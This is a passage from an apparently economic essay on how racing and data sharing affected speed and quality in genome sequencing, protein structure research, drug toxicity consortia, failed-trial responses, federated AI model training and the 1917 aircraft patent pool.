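The pact prevented public laboratories from owning what they sequenced, which removed one reason for them to race each other. In Gan's model, laboratories that all publish immediately slow down for this reason. But Celera did not publish immediately, and its presence gave the public laboratories a new reason to hurry, because Celera could not restrict any gene they released first. They largely succeeded, as Celera exclusively held only 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, or 6 percent, when it published its draft.

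### Was the draft a cut corner?

The public draft traded quality for speed. It left out about 10 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes and had almost 148,000 gaps. In places the order of the pieces was unknown, and some stretches appeared twice by mistake. The laboratories had read each letter in the draft portions four or five times on average, compared with nine or ten times for finished sequence.

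The project did later finish the sequence, declaring it complete in April 2003, two years before its original deadline. By May 2004 only 341 gaps remained, and the sequence covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes. It had about one error per 100,000 letters, a tenth of the error rate allowed by the standard set in Bermuda. Scientists who used the draft had to put up with its faults for two or three years, but they got most of the genome much sooner.

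Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues audited the finished sequence in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, resequencing 197 samples that covered 34 million letters from seven laboratories. All the laboratories met the standard, although the most accurate made only a sixth as many errors as the least accurate. Twelve samples contained a serious error, one affecting at least 50 letters in a row. The auditors were not complete outsiders, because they worked at Stanford, which had sequenced part of the genome, but they collected new data instead of relying on the laboratories' own error estimates.

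Schmutz and colleagues also found signs of pressure. Laboratories had adjusted their quality thresholds as production goals changed, and production pressure was one influence on how strictly they dealt with gaps. The audit is little help in judging how careful the laboratories were during the race itself, because it covered sequence submitted between February 2001 and mid-2002, after Celera had stopped. The auditors expected sequence from the project's early years to contain more errors.

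Celera never finished its draft. Its customers were paying to see the data early, and it would presumably have gained little by spending two years closing gaps that the public project would close for free. Public funders had promised a finished genome and still had to deliver it after the race was over.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003, anyone could view Celera's draft after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academic scientists could use it for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, which gave them a lead of up to two years. They knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003 but, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

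Williams estimated the effect of these restrictions in three ways. The simplest was to compare Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories used 3 percent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. These differences exaggerate the effect because the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes. After adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

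Williams also followed the same genes over time. Scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on a gene while Celera controlled it, a large difference given that the average was only 0.24. There was no surge of papers just after the restrictions ended, which there would have been if scientists had only been holding back finished work.

The cleanest comparison is between Celera's genes that the public project released in 2002 and those it released a year later. There were 1,047 in the first group and 635 in the second, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it was released. New papers on the two groups soon appeared at similar rates. But scientists still knew less about the later group for years, a gap consistent with permanently losing a year of research. Some of the missing research effort may have gone into other genes instead, in which case the total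 loss to science was smaller.

Williams did not measure the benefit of Celera's entry, but the figures are enough for a rough comparison with the harm from the restrictions. If each year of restrictions set back research on a gene by a year, 1,047 genes lost one year and 635 lost two. That is a total of 2,317 years, or an average of about one month across all 27,882 genes. Assuming that all genes are equally valuable, the gain was larger than the loss if Celera brought the whole sequence forward by more than about a month. Williams suggests that society might have had the speed without the restrictions if, for example, a public funder had bought Celera's rights and released the data.

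Gene patents seem to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. Two methods that account for this both suggest that, on average, patents had no important effect on later work.

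The results may differ because a patent publishes the sequence for everyone to read, whereas Celera's contracts limited what people could do with its data. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share Celera's data with her graduate students. If this explanation is right, quick access to data was the most valuable part of the Bermuda Principles, and keeping genes free of patents mattered less than many scientists thought.

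### Why drug companies paid for a free map

Drug companies also made a data pact. Human DNA varies between people at about one letter in a thousand. These variants, called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), help researchers find genes that contribute to disease. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company that planned to build private SNP databases and patent the most promising variants. In April 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust formed the SNP Consortium to produce a public SNP map instead.

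The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least half of them. At the time, the main public database held only about 4,000, according to Bioprocess Online (1999). Press reports put the cost at $45 million, and the consortium's own budget in July was $44 million, with $3 million from each company and $14 million from the Wellcome Trust. As Russo pointed out in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, any company working alone would have had to spend tens of millions, so the consortium saved its members much duplicated work. It hired academic laboratories to do the work, set them quarterly production targets, and could move work away from any that fell behind.

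The Bermuda laboratories published their findings at once, but the consortium held each SNP back until it had located the SNP in the genome, because outsiders might otherwise have patented the same variant. It filed patent applications to prove when it had made each discovery, and planned to convert them into registrations that would block other people's patents without giving the consortium one. It planned to release its findings quarterly in the first year and monthly in the second, and gave members no early access. The Structural Genomics Consortium later managed without patents or a delay in publishing.

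The consortium had released 1.4 million SNPs by the end of 2001, nearly five times its target, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. It exceeded the target partly because the Human Genome Project's rapidly growing public data helped it find and locate SNPs much faster than planned. The two projects began working together in 2000. Daily release therefore sped up research well beyond the laboratories that had agreed to it.

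Sturdy argues that the drug companies were defending their dominant position, not acting out of public spirit. Biotechnology companies hoped to sell or license DNA data that drug makers needed, and free data would leave them with much less to sell. Merck had used the same tactic in 1994, when it put an initial $10 million into the public release of gene fragments. A year earlier, its rival SmithKline Beecham had made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to another company's fragments, but it later helped found the SNP Consortium. SmithKline's support for open data evidently depended on whether it could own the data.

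Reports from 1999 support this view. The consortium released its data freely to prevent smaller companies from patenting the same genes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application*. BioWorld described drug companies "looking nervously" at Genset, which expected to have a map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of the year. Such a map was Genset's product, but it was precompetitive for companies that made their money from drugs.

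Maxson Jones and colleagues instead attribute the Bermuda Principles to scientists' desire for better data and public funders' power to insist on sharing. Their account is a good reply to the claim that drug companies created the whole system of open genome data, but it does not explain why those companies paid for the SNP map. The companies' own planning documents show that they had considered leaving the work to specialist firms and buying licences.

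A stronger defence of the consortium is that everyone could use its results on equal terms. Small companies and universities got the map free, on the same day as Pfizer. Alan Williamson of Merck similarly defended that company's earlier project, arguing that free data would lead to more patentable inventions once researchers had worked out what each gene did. Sturdy answers that free data still favours companies with the money and laboratories to exploit it. Both points are reasonable, and the companies' motives don't show how much the public gained. If SNP patents would have had as little effect on research as gene patents did, the consortium may have changed who paid for the data more than how quickly science advanced.

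The consortium did help end the race to own SNPs. Sturdy writes that by 2005 even its boldest commercial rivals had accepted that they had little to lose by making their SNPs public. The consortium could do this because it produced far more data than its rivals, whereas Celera kept pace with the public project until both published their drafts.

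## Racing and quality in protein structure research

The audit of the human genome came too late to show how careful laboratories were while they were racing Celera. Protein structure research offers a better test because a public archive scores all structures by the same rules, and some contributors gain much less than others from being first.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape helps determine what it does in the body. A protein structure is a three-dimensional model of that shape. Drugs typically work by binding to a protein, so chemists who know its shape can design a molecule to fit it.

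Until recently, biologists determined most protein structures by X-ray crystallography. In this method, they grow crystals of the protein, largely by trial and error, and fire X-rays at them. They then build a model of the protein and adjust it until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. They can improve a structure by growing better crystals or working longer on the model, but every extra week gives rivals more time to publish first.

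### What a team loses by coming second

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Two teams that solve the same protein should reach much the same answer, so the second has little new to report. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. That gap gives the winner about 56 percent of the two teams' combined citations, a smaller share than scientists' fear of being "scooped" might suggest. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein reported that beaten teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all.

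### How Hill and Stein measured racing and quality

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, the public archive in which most journals and funders have required biologists to deposit their structures since the late 1990s. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into one index:

- Resolution is the smallest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms, biologists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of individual atoms mean nothing.
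- R-free measures how badly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the biologist sets aside and does not use to build it.
- Ramachandran outliers are implausible angles in the protein's backbone, which are usually mistakes.

The archive calculates or checks all three, so biologists cannot make their own work look better than it is. In 2014, it applied the same checks to its older structures.

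Hill and Stein started with 128,876 X-ray structures that biologists had deposited by 2018. They kept only the first structure of each protein, because a race to be first ends with that structure, and they excluded projects with more than one structure. After a few smaller exclusions, 20,434 structures remained.

Competition was harder to measure because biologists keep quiet about what they are working on. Hill and Stein used a protein's importance as a stand-in, reasoning that important proteins attract more teams. To estimate importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts a biologist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but they track competition. A race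 was detectable if a second team had already deposited the same protein when the first team's structure became public. About 10 percent of the structures with high predicted importance were in such a race, compared with 6 percent of those with low predicted importance.

University and company laboratories finished structures of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance about two and a half months sooner than structures of those at the 10th percentile, but their quality was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the median to about the 25th percentile.

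Such a difference can matter to patients. A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but one proposed standard for designing drugs requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of at most 0.25. About 35 percent of these laboratories' structures miss the resolution threshold and 45 percent miss the R-free threshold.

### Could important proteins simply be harder?

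Large proteins are generally harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size, but this reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained when they compared structures from the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't be the whole explanation. The difference in speed shrank in that comparison and could have been due to chance.

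Hill and Stein's most direct measure of racing gives a weaker result. Teams in detectable races finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein think this is because a biologist who fears a rival will hurry whether or not the rival exists. That is plausible, but it means the finding about quality depends on how well a protein's importance reflects that fear.

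Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations worse, although they were slightly less complex on average. But if racing caused this whole difference, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, though Hill and Stein warn that this is an extreme comparison. Human proteins may well be harder to work with in ways that size doesn't capture.

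A survey experiment gives clearer evidence of cause, but only about what scientists say they would do. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was very likely to be working on something similar, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Biologists told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest. Their scores were 3.4 percent lower for checks before submission, and 5 to 10 percent lower for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

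The biologists surveyed expected to cut the time needed by a third while skipping few checks. But they may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners, and only about one in ten of those invited completed the survey.

### Scientists with less to gain from being first

About a fifth of the structures in the sample came from structural genomics groups. Since the early 2000s, these groups have aimed to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later structures easier to determine. Their scientists are less concerned with publishing first, and most of their structures never appear in a journal.

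| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the sample | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share in a detectable race | 8% | 3% |
| Share with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Average time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Extra time spent on important proteins | −2.5 months | +1.8 months |
| Quality of important proteins relative to unimportant ones (standard deviations) | −0.65 | −0.26 |

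The link between importance and poor quality was about 60 percent weaker in the structural genomics groups than in other laboratories. The two did work of about equal quality on the least important proteins, and the gap widened as importance rose. This is what one would expect if fear of rivals lowers quality. The structural genomics groups also spent longer on important proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them.

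Structural genomics groups released their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they did not wait for a paper to be ready. Where the race to publish was weaker, then, release was faster and the work was more careful.

Incentives may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Structural genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins, although adjusting for size barely changed the result. They also named an average of eight scientists per structure, compared with fewer than five elsewhere. If extra staff help most with difficult and important proteins, the larger teams alone could have narrowed the gap. A group that wants to cover many proteins may also find it easier to abandon one that crystallises badly, while a laboratory that has spent years on a famous protein may publish whatever structure it can get.

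Structural genomics groups still produced somewhat worse structures for important proteins. Either these scientists also compete a little, or important proteins are harder in ways that Hill and Stein could not measure. Hill and Stein prefer to subtract this gap, which leaves a competition effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which they consider a conservative estimate.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about consortia of rival companies. Hill and Stein describe structural genomics researchers as federally funded scientists, and only one of the groups they discuss, the Structural Genomics Consortium, lets drug companies pool research. The comparison shows what happens when scientists' careers depend less on being first, so a consortium whose members still race each other to publish might see no such benefit.

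### The cost of doing the work again

The Human Genome Project could fill the gaps in its own draft, but a biologist who wants a higher-resolution protein structure usually has to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year but rushes and gets 3.0 in six months. A second team then needs a full year to reach 2.5, so the field spends 18 months on a structure that one careful team could have finished in 12.

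Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

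The lower figures are more believable. The $6.6 billion covers all 54,816 repeated structures, but about 34,000 did not improve on the original. The $2.3 billion covers only the 18,963 that met the strictest definition of an improvement. Even that may overstate the cost of racing, because later teams often had better equipment and might have repeated a careful structure too. However, the estimate leaves out any harm from waiting four years for a structure good enough to design drugs with, as well as the benefit of having a rough structure a few months sooner.

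In the early days of the field, biologists had an informal way to avoid the problem. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it alone while it worked out the structure. Teams still competed usefully to grow crystals, the stage where chance matters most, but the custom let them do the later work, which needs more patience, without the harm of racing. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom broke down and biologists became secretive. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's progress.

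### The Structural Genomics Consortium

The Wellcome Trust, several Canadian research organisations and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline founded the consortium, according to ASBMB's *Targeting 20,000 proteins by 2035*. By 2013, its funders included eight drug companies. Nine, including Pfizer, Bayer and Takeda, took part in its 2020–2025 phase.

According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a member that pays €5 million can nominate proteins for the consortium to solve, name a member of its board and place scientists in its laboratories. The member does not own the results, because the consortium's rules require it to release them openly and without patents, including anything its scientists develop with a company. Members therefore pay to influence which proteins the consortium solves first, while everyone benefits from the results.

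The consortium's head, Aled Edwards, told SciBX (2014) that a company gets a dollar's worth of research for each dollar it spends on its own, but ten dollars' worth or more for each dollar it spends through the consortium and its network. Edwards was not a neutral judge, but the same cost-sharing logic applied at SEMATECH.

The consortium also tries to avoid crowded fields. Creative Commons' *Identifying drug targets one protein at a time* (2013) describes academics and drug companies wasting resources by competing over the same small group of proteins, while the consortium deliberately picks proteins with little or no literature. This is a good way to reduce duplication, but, as with the Biomarkers Consortium, it makes the consortium a poor test of whether sharing slows racing.

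The consortium had released 1,195 protein structures by 2013 and more than 4,000 by June 2026. At one point it was producing over a quarter of the world's new human protein structures, according to Ontario Genomics' *Structural Genomics Consortium*. It has since moved towards chemical probes, molecules that act on a particular protein so that scientists can find out what it does. It has developed more than 200 with its partners and gives them away on the same terms as its structures.

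### What drug companies said they gained

The consortium commissioned an evaluation from RAND Europe, a research institute, which worked with Canada's Institute on Governance. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* reports that funders valued the consortium's work as reliable and easy to reproduce. Many saw it as a way to "de-risk" new areas of science by finding out whether an unfamiliar protein was worth pursuing before they committed much of their own money. The praise for reliability fits Hill and Stein's findings, but it is the opinion of people who had chosen to pay for the work.

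Many interviewees also said that the consortium made research fast and efficient. According to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, company representatives mentioned pooling resources, sharing expertise and spending less on bureaucracy. These comments concern the shared research, and RAND Europe's summary does not report that companies' own drug programmes moved faster.

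People connected with the consortium have made stronger claims. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2015) describes companies using the consortium's research materials every day in their internal programmes. The University of Oxford's event description, *Reconstructing drug discovery*, says the consortium's work led drug companies to start new private programmes. If so, shared groundwork led to more private research, as in Flamm and Wang's example of two chip makers. Neither source estimates how much time companies saved.

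The evaluators struggled to measure economic benefits because many other laboratories contribute to any new drug. They cited one spin-out, Tensha Therapeutics, that had raised $15 million. A second spin-out estimated that better information about which antibodies work might save $1 billion in research spending.

### After AI structure prediction

Hill and Stein's data end in 2018. Two years later, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted many protein structures from their amino acid sequences, often about as accurately as an experiment. Many proteins now have a good predicted structure before anyone determines one by experiment, so the reward for the first experimental structure has presumably fallen. The gap in quality between structures of important and unimportant proteins may have narrowed too, so it would be a mistake to project the cost of repairs forward from the years before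 2018.

The evidence about how scientists respond to rivals is less dated. It concerns people who can finish sooner by taking less care, and the survey found much the same response in fields unrelated to proteins. Experiments also remain part of drug research. Käck and Sjögren (2025), in *Macromolecular crystallography from an industrial perspective*, report that their employer, AstraZeneca, now collects all its crystal data at synchrotrons, large facilities that produce intense X-rays.

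AlphaFold also shows how far open data can speed up a field. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had filled over half a century for other purposes. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) now wants to build a similar public resource for drug discovery, with data on which small molecules bind to which proteins. It says AI developers don't have enough good data of this kind. A laboratory can send in a purified protein and learn which molecules bind to it if it lets the consortium share the results with everyone. This is capability sharing, and the consortium says it aims to make early drug discovery faster and cheaper.

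## Drug companies' shared toxicity data and news of failed trials

The members of the Structural Genomics Consortium share protein structures, which none of them sells. Evidence that a compound damages the liver or kidneys is more sensitive, because rivals can learn from it what a company is working on and where it has failed. It is also valuable, since organ damage stops at least a third of all drug candidates, according to Nature Biotechnology. Drug companies have pooled some of this evidence through two consortia, and they also announce many of their failed trials. Researchers understand fairly well how rivals react to those announcements, but they have much less evidence on what the consortia achieved.

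### Shared tests for kidney damage

When companies test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, they have long checked for kidney damage by measuring urea and creatinine, two waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys stop filtering properly. By then the damage may be considerable. Scientists at Merck and Novartis identified proteins in urine that could reveal damage earlier, and checked how well they worked. They shared their findings with the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The Critical Path Institute ran this consortium, which included scientists from 16 drug companies.

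A private safety test is of limited use if regulators don't trust it. The consortium applied jointly to the FDA, the American drug regulator, and its European counterpart, and was the first group of drug companies to propose new safety tests together. Both regulators agreed in 2008 to consider results from seven of the urine tests, as Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) reports. The FDA's letter covered only studies in rats. Secrecy was a fairly small obstacle, because a company can share a urine test without revealing which drugs it is developing.

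Acceptance for human trials took another ten years. In July 2015 the consortium and the Biomarkers Consortium submitted a measure combining six urine markers, according to the FDA. The FDA accepted it in October 2018, the first time it had accepted a safety marker for use in people, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Companies can use it on healthy volunteers in Phase I trials, the first and smallest human trials, but only alongside the usual kidney tests.

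Most research on the original seven tests has measured how well they detect damage. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review* includes an analysis of whether each protein added anything to the two blood tests, and the Critical Path Institute (2010) reports that ten papers that year also compared the new tests with the old ones. Such comparisons can show that a test finds kidney damage in rats, but nobody appears to have measured whether using the tests meant that fewer people suffered kidney damage.

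### eTOX's archive of animal studies

The European eTOX project went further and pooled the results of companies' own toxicity studies. Drug companies had decades of reports on these studies in their archives, mostly on paper or as PDF files, so even their own scientists struggled to search them. In January 2010, 13 drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Bayer, set out to build a shared database with 11 academic partners and six smaller companies.

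Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* that the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds by the end of 2016. Most of the studies were on rats or dogs, and three-quarters lasted four weeks or less. Only about a fifth of the compounds were approved drugs. The reports had never been published, so rivals would have had no other way to learn many of these results.

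The companies shared their reports through an "honest broker", Lhasa Limited, which hosted the database, according to Lab News' *Big data for understanding small molecules; a case study*. Lhasa signed a separate confidentiality agreement with each company. Each company decided which of its data were confidential, and the database left out the chemical structures of a quarter of the compounds. Companies could also install the whole system behind their own firewalls. This probably mattered a good deal, because a search for a particular molecule could reveal what a company was working on.

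These protections made model developers wait while companies decided what they could release, and the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) says that legal clearance delayed the use of the data. It recommends that future projects agree at the start on how much of the data will be non-confidential. Companies also used different words for the same injuries, so the project had to reduce 105,000 descriptions to 7,300 standard terms.

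Chemists who suspect that one part of a new molecule harms the liver can search the database for other compounds with the same part and see what share of them affected the liver. They need to compare this with the rate for all compounds, which was 965 of 1,854 in four-week rat studies. If compounds with the suspect part affected the liver clearly more often, the chemists can change that part and keep the rest of the molecule.

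The database also reduces duplication, because a company can sometimes compare its compound with a rival's without doing another animal study. If several companies' drugs act on the same protein and cause the same injury, acting on that protein is probably the cause, and a new molecule aimed at it may cause the injury too.

Sanz and colleagues, who took part in the project, write that companies now use the system in their daily work and that the partners built nearly 200 predictive models. But they do not report how many toxic compounds companies stopped before human trials, or how many months or animals the system saved. Outsiders got little of the data. The project planned to release a free sample of 96 anonymised studies, and its partners started selling access to the non-confidential data in 2017.

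### What companies do when a rival's drug fails

News of a failed trial gives a rival company a reason to stop developing its own drug and a reason to continue. If its drug works in the same way, it may fail too, so the company should consider stopping. But the company also has one fewer competitor, so its drug will earn more if it succeeds.

In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that epacadostat, its cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited a competitor's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

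Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tested whether this reaction is typical, using 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was a drug in development for a particular disease, and all were in Phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared companies that had just learned of a rival's failure with companies at the same stage and in the same disease area that had not. Drugs counted as using the same technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way.

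| Rival drug that failed | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects, within two quarters of the news |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | −5% (could be chance) |

Companies are therefore much more likely to stop developing their own drug after a close rival fails, even though they would gain most from that rival's absence. The bad news about their own drug outweighs the benefit of less competition. That benefit matters only in less crowded markets, where companies were significantly more likely to continue after a rival with a different technology failed. They had learned nothing bad about their own drug, and losing one rival improved their prospects more than it would have in a crowded market.

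Even with this doubling, most companies carried on. In an average quarter, companies officially ended 1.2 percent of projects. At that rate, doubling means that about 5 in 100 companies stop within six months of the news instead of 2 or 3. Companies also abandon some projects without announcing it. When Krieger included these, the average rose to 4 percent a quarter, and the pattern of reactions was much the same.

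Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects that had recently entered Phase II, most of which were too new to have their own results, and found effects of about the same size. Companies were also no more likely to stop a project in the months before the rival's announcement, so the news itself probably caused most of the change.

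Companies with drugs in Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, did not react to Phase II failures. Krieger attributes this to the better information they had about their own drugs. That is reasonable, though a company that has already spent heavily may also be reluctant to give up.

Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have ended 5 percent fewer projects and run another 1,683 project-quarters of Phase II trials. By that estimate, companies redirected over $2 billion of research spending because of news of failures. These figures are rough and assume that companies would have started the same projects without such news, which they probably wouldn't have. Projects with more than five rivals using the same technology were 24 percent more likely to end at any given point in Phase II. Krieger suggests that companies take weaker drugs into trials when they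 expect to learn from rivals' results. If so, companies that can learn from rivals' failures stop sooner but also start riskier trials.

Companies most often stopped because a drug did not work well enough or because it was unsafe, and Krieger's main estimates combine the two, so not all of this can be treated as a response to danger. The first announcement often gives little detail, and a full account may appear years later or never, so a company may know that a rival has stopped without knowing whether patients were harmed. An archive like eTOX could help because it records injuries, though only in animals.

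Failures also seem to inform later research. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* found that patents on failed drugs received fewer citations than patents on successful ones, but more than patents on drugs with no test results.

### Safer drugs or earlier trials?

Shared safety knowledge can make companies more careful, but it can also lead them to keep developing compounds they would otherwise abandon. Only 40 to 60 percent of harmful effects in animal studies predict harm in human trials, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009). Companies therefore abandon some compounds that would not have harmed human kidneys, or whose effects doctors could have managed by watching for early signs of damage.

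A more sensitive kidney test can help a company discover that a compound is harmful before people take it. It can also let the company go ahead with a compound it would otherwise have dropped, and stop the trial at the first sign of injury. Patients may gain a useful drug, but volunteers bear some of the risk the test was supposed to remove.

The organisations behind both consortia wanted speed as well as safety. According to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, the Critical Path Institute's stated mission is to accelerate the approval of medical products, and that of eTOX's parent body is to speed up drug development. The eTOX Consortium expected early warnings of toxicity to save time, money and animals.

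Regulators limit how far companies can trade safety for speed. The 2018 decision allows the six urine markers only in addition to the usual kidney tests, so a company can't save time by dropping those tests. It can still choose to test riskier compounds.

No study appears to have measured how companies divided the benefit between safety and speed. Researchers could compare eTOX's 13 companies with similar companies outside the project, before and after the members gained access to the data. They would need to count injuries among trial volunteers and the months between the first animal study and the first human dose. They would also need to check whether the members had started testing riskier compounds, which could leave the number of injuries unchanged even if the database worked well.

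### Training a shared model on private data

Drug companies can now learn from each other's data without showing it to anyone. In October 2025, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda announced that they would jointly train OpenFold3, a public AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and how other molecules bind to them. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the companies wanted a more powerful tool that would still protect their secrets.

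The companies used federated learning. Each company trained a copy of the model on its own computers, and the software company Apheris provided the technology to combine the changes into one shared model. Only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, left each company. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, tests with simulated attacks confirm that the trained models do not leak sensitive information.

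The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on another 1,056. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the model placed a drug-like molecule correctly on its protein in 46.8 percent of cases, up from 28.9 percent before the joint training. It beat the best public model by 10 percentage points on this measure, and it beat every version trained on one company's data alone. The last comparison is the best evidence that sharing helped, because it separates the benefit of pooling data from the benefit of having private data. All the test structures came from the same five companies, so the gain may be smaller on structures from other sources.

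Training took less than ten weeks, compared with seven years for eTOX. This comparison overstates the difference, because the ten weeks exclude everything before the first joint training run. Almost a year passed between the project's announcement and press reports of its results in September 2026. Still, the companies avoided eTOX's slowest step, which was deciding report by report what others could see.

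This is capability sharing, and only members benefit directly, because they own the resulting model. Four companies are now training a second model to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins, so they can find and improve drug candidates more easily. The published results concern accuracy, and it is too early to know whether any drug will reach patients sooner.

Companies could use the same method to train a joint model on toxicity data. The model could warn toxicologists of an injury, but the animal studies behind the warning would stay with the companies that ran them. eTOX, by contrast, lets toxicologists look up the studies behind its warnings and judge whether the injury matters for people.

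## Shared research and shared safety data in aviation

The effects of sharing should be easier to judge in aviation than in the drug industry, where nobody has counted the injuries that companies prevented by sharing toxicity data. Investigators record every fatal airline crash, and American aviation companies have tried sharing both capabilities and safety information. Aircraft makers pooled their patents from 1917 to 1975, and a government laboratory did research for all of them. Airlines have worked together to prevent accidents since 1997 and have pooled records of ordinary flights since 2007.

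### The patent pool of 1917

The pool ended a long patent fight over how to keep an aircraft level. The Wright brothers did it by twisting the wings, but their 1906 patent claimed any method of moving the edges of the two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, as all aircraft did by 1915. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville Wright won in 1914. Curtiss then changed the flap controls slightly, so the litigation had to start again. By 1917, Wright-Martin, the company that then held the patent, was demanding $1,000 for every aircraft anyone built. Bittlingmayer recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (1988) that some companies hesitated to accept military contracts because they feared a lawsuit.

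The United States government pressed for a settlement shortly before the country entered the First World War. Wright-Martin agreed only after Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents. In July 1917 the aircraft makers founded the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run a pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. The patents may have been less of an obstacle than the government thought. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, from a website about the Wrights, cites research showing that aircraft production and investment were already rising before 1917.

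Members paid the association $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss's company. In return, they could use all of each other's patents on aircraft structures, including future ones. The pool did not cover engines or instruments. An inventor could ask a board of arbitrators for royalties on a radical advance, but the board awarded money for only 51 patents in the six years to 1935, when the pool held 750. By 1933 the Wright and Curtiss companies had collected $4 million between them, and all the other patent holders together had collected $360,000.

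Such terms remove much of the reward for inventing something patentable, because every rival can use it at once. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that share everything but set their own budgets spend much less on research. The American government made a similar argument in 1972, when it sued the association and 20 manufacturers. In its press release, the Department of Justice (1972) charged that the pool had delayed research. The complaint, Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), alleged that the members had also agreed not to buy an outsider's invention on terms that would shut the other members out. Under such an agreement, an independent inventor could not get them to bid against each other for exclusive rights. The eight largest aircraft makers, which did 88 percent of the industry's work in 1966, all belonged to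 the pool. A government lawyer later described the pool as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The two sides settled in 1975 and the pool ended, so no court decided whether it had delayed research.

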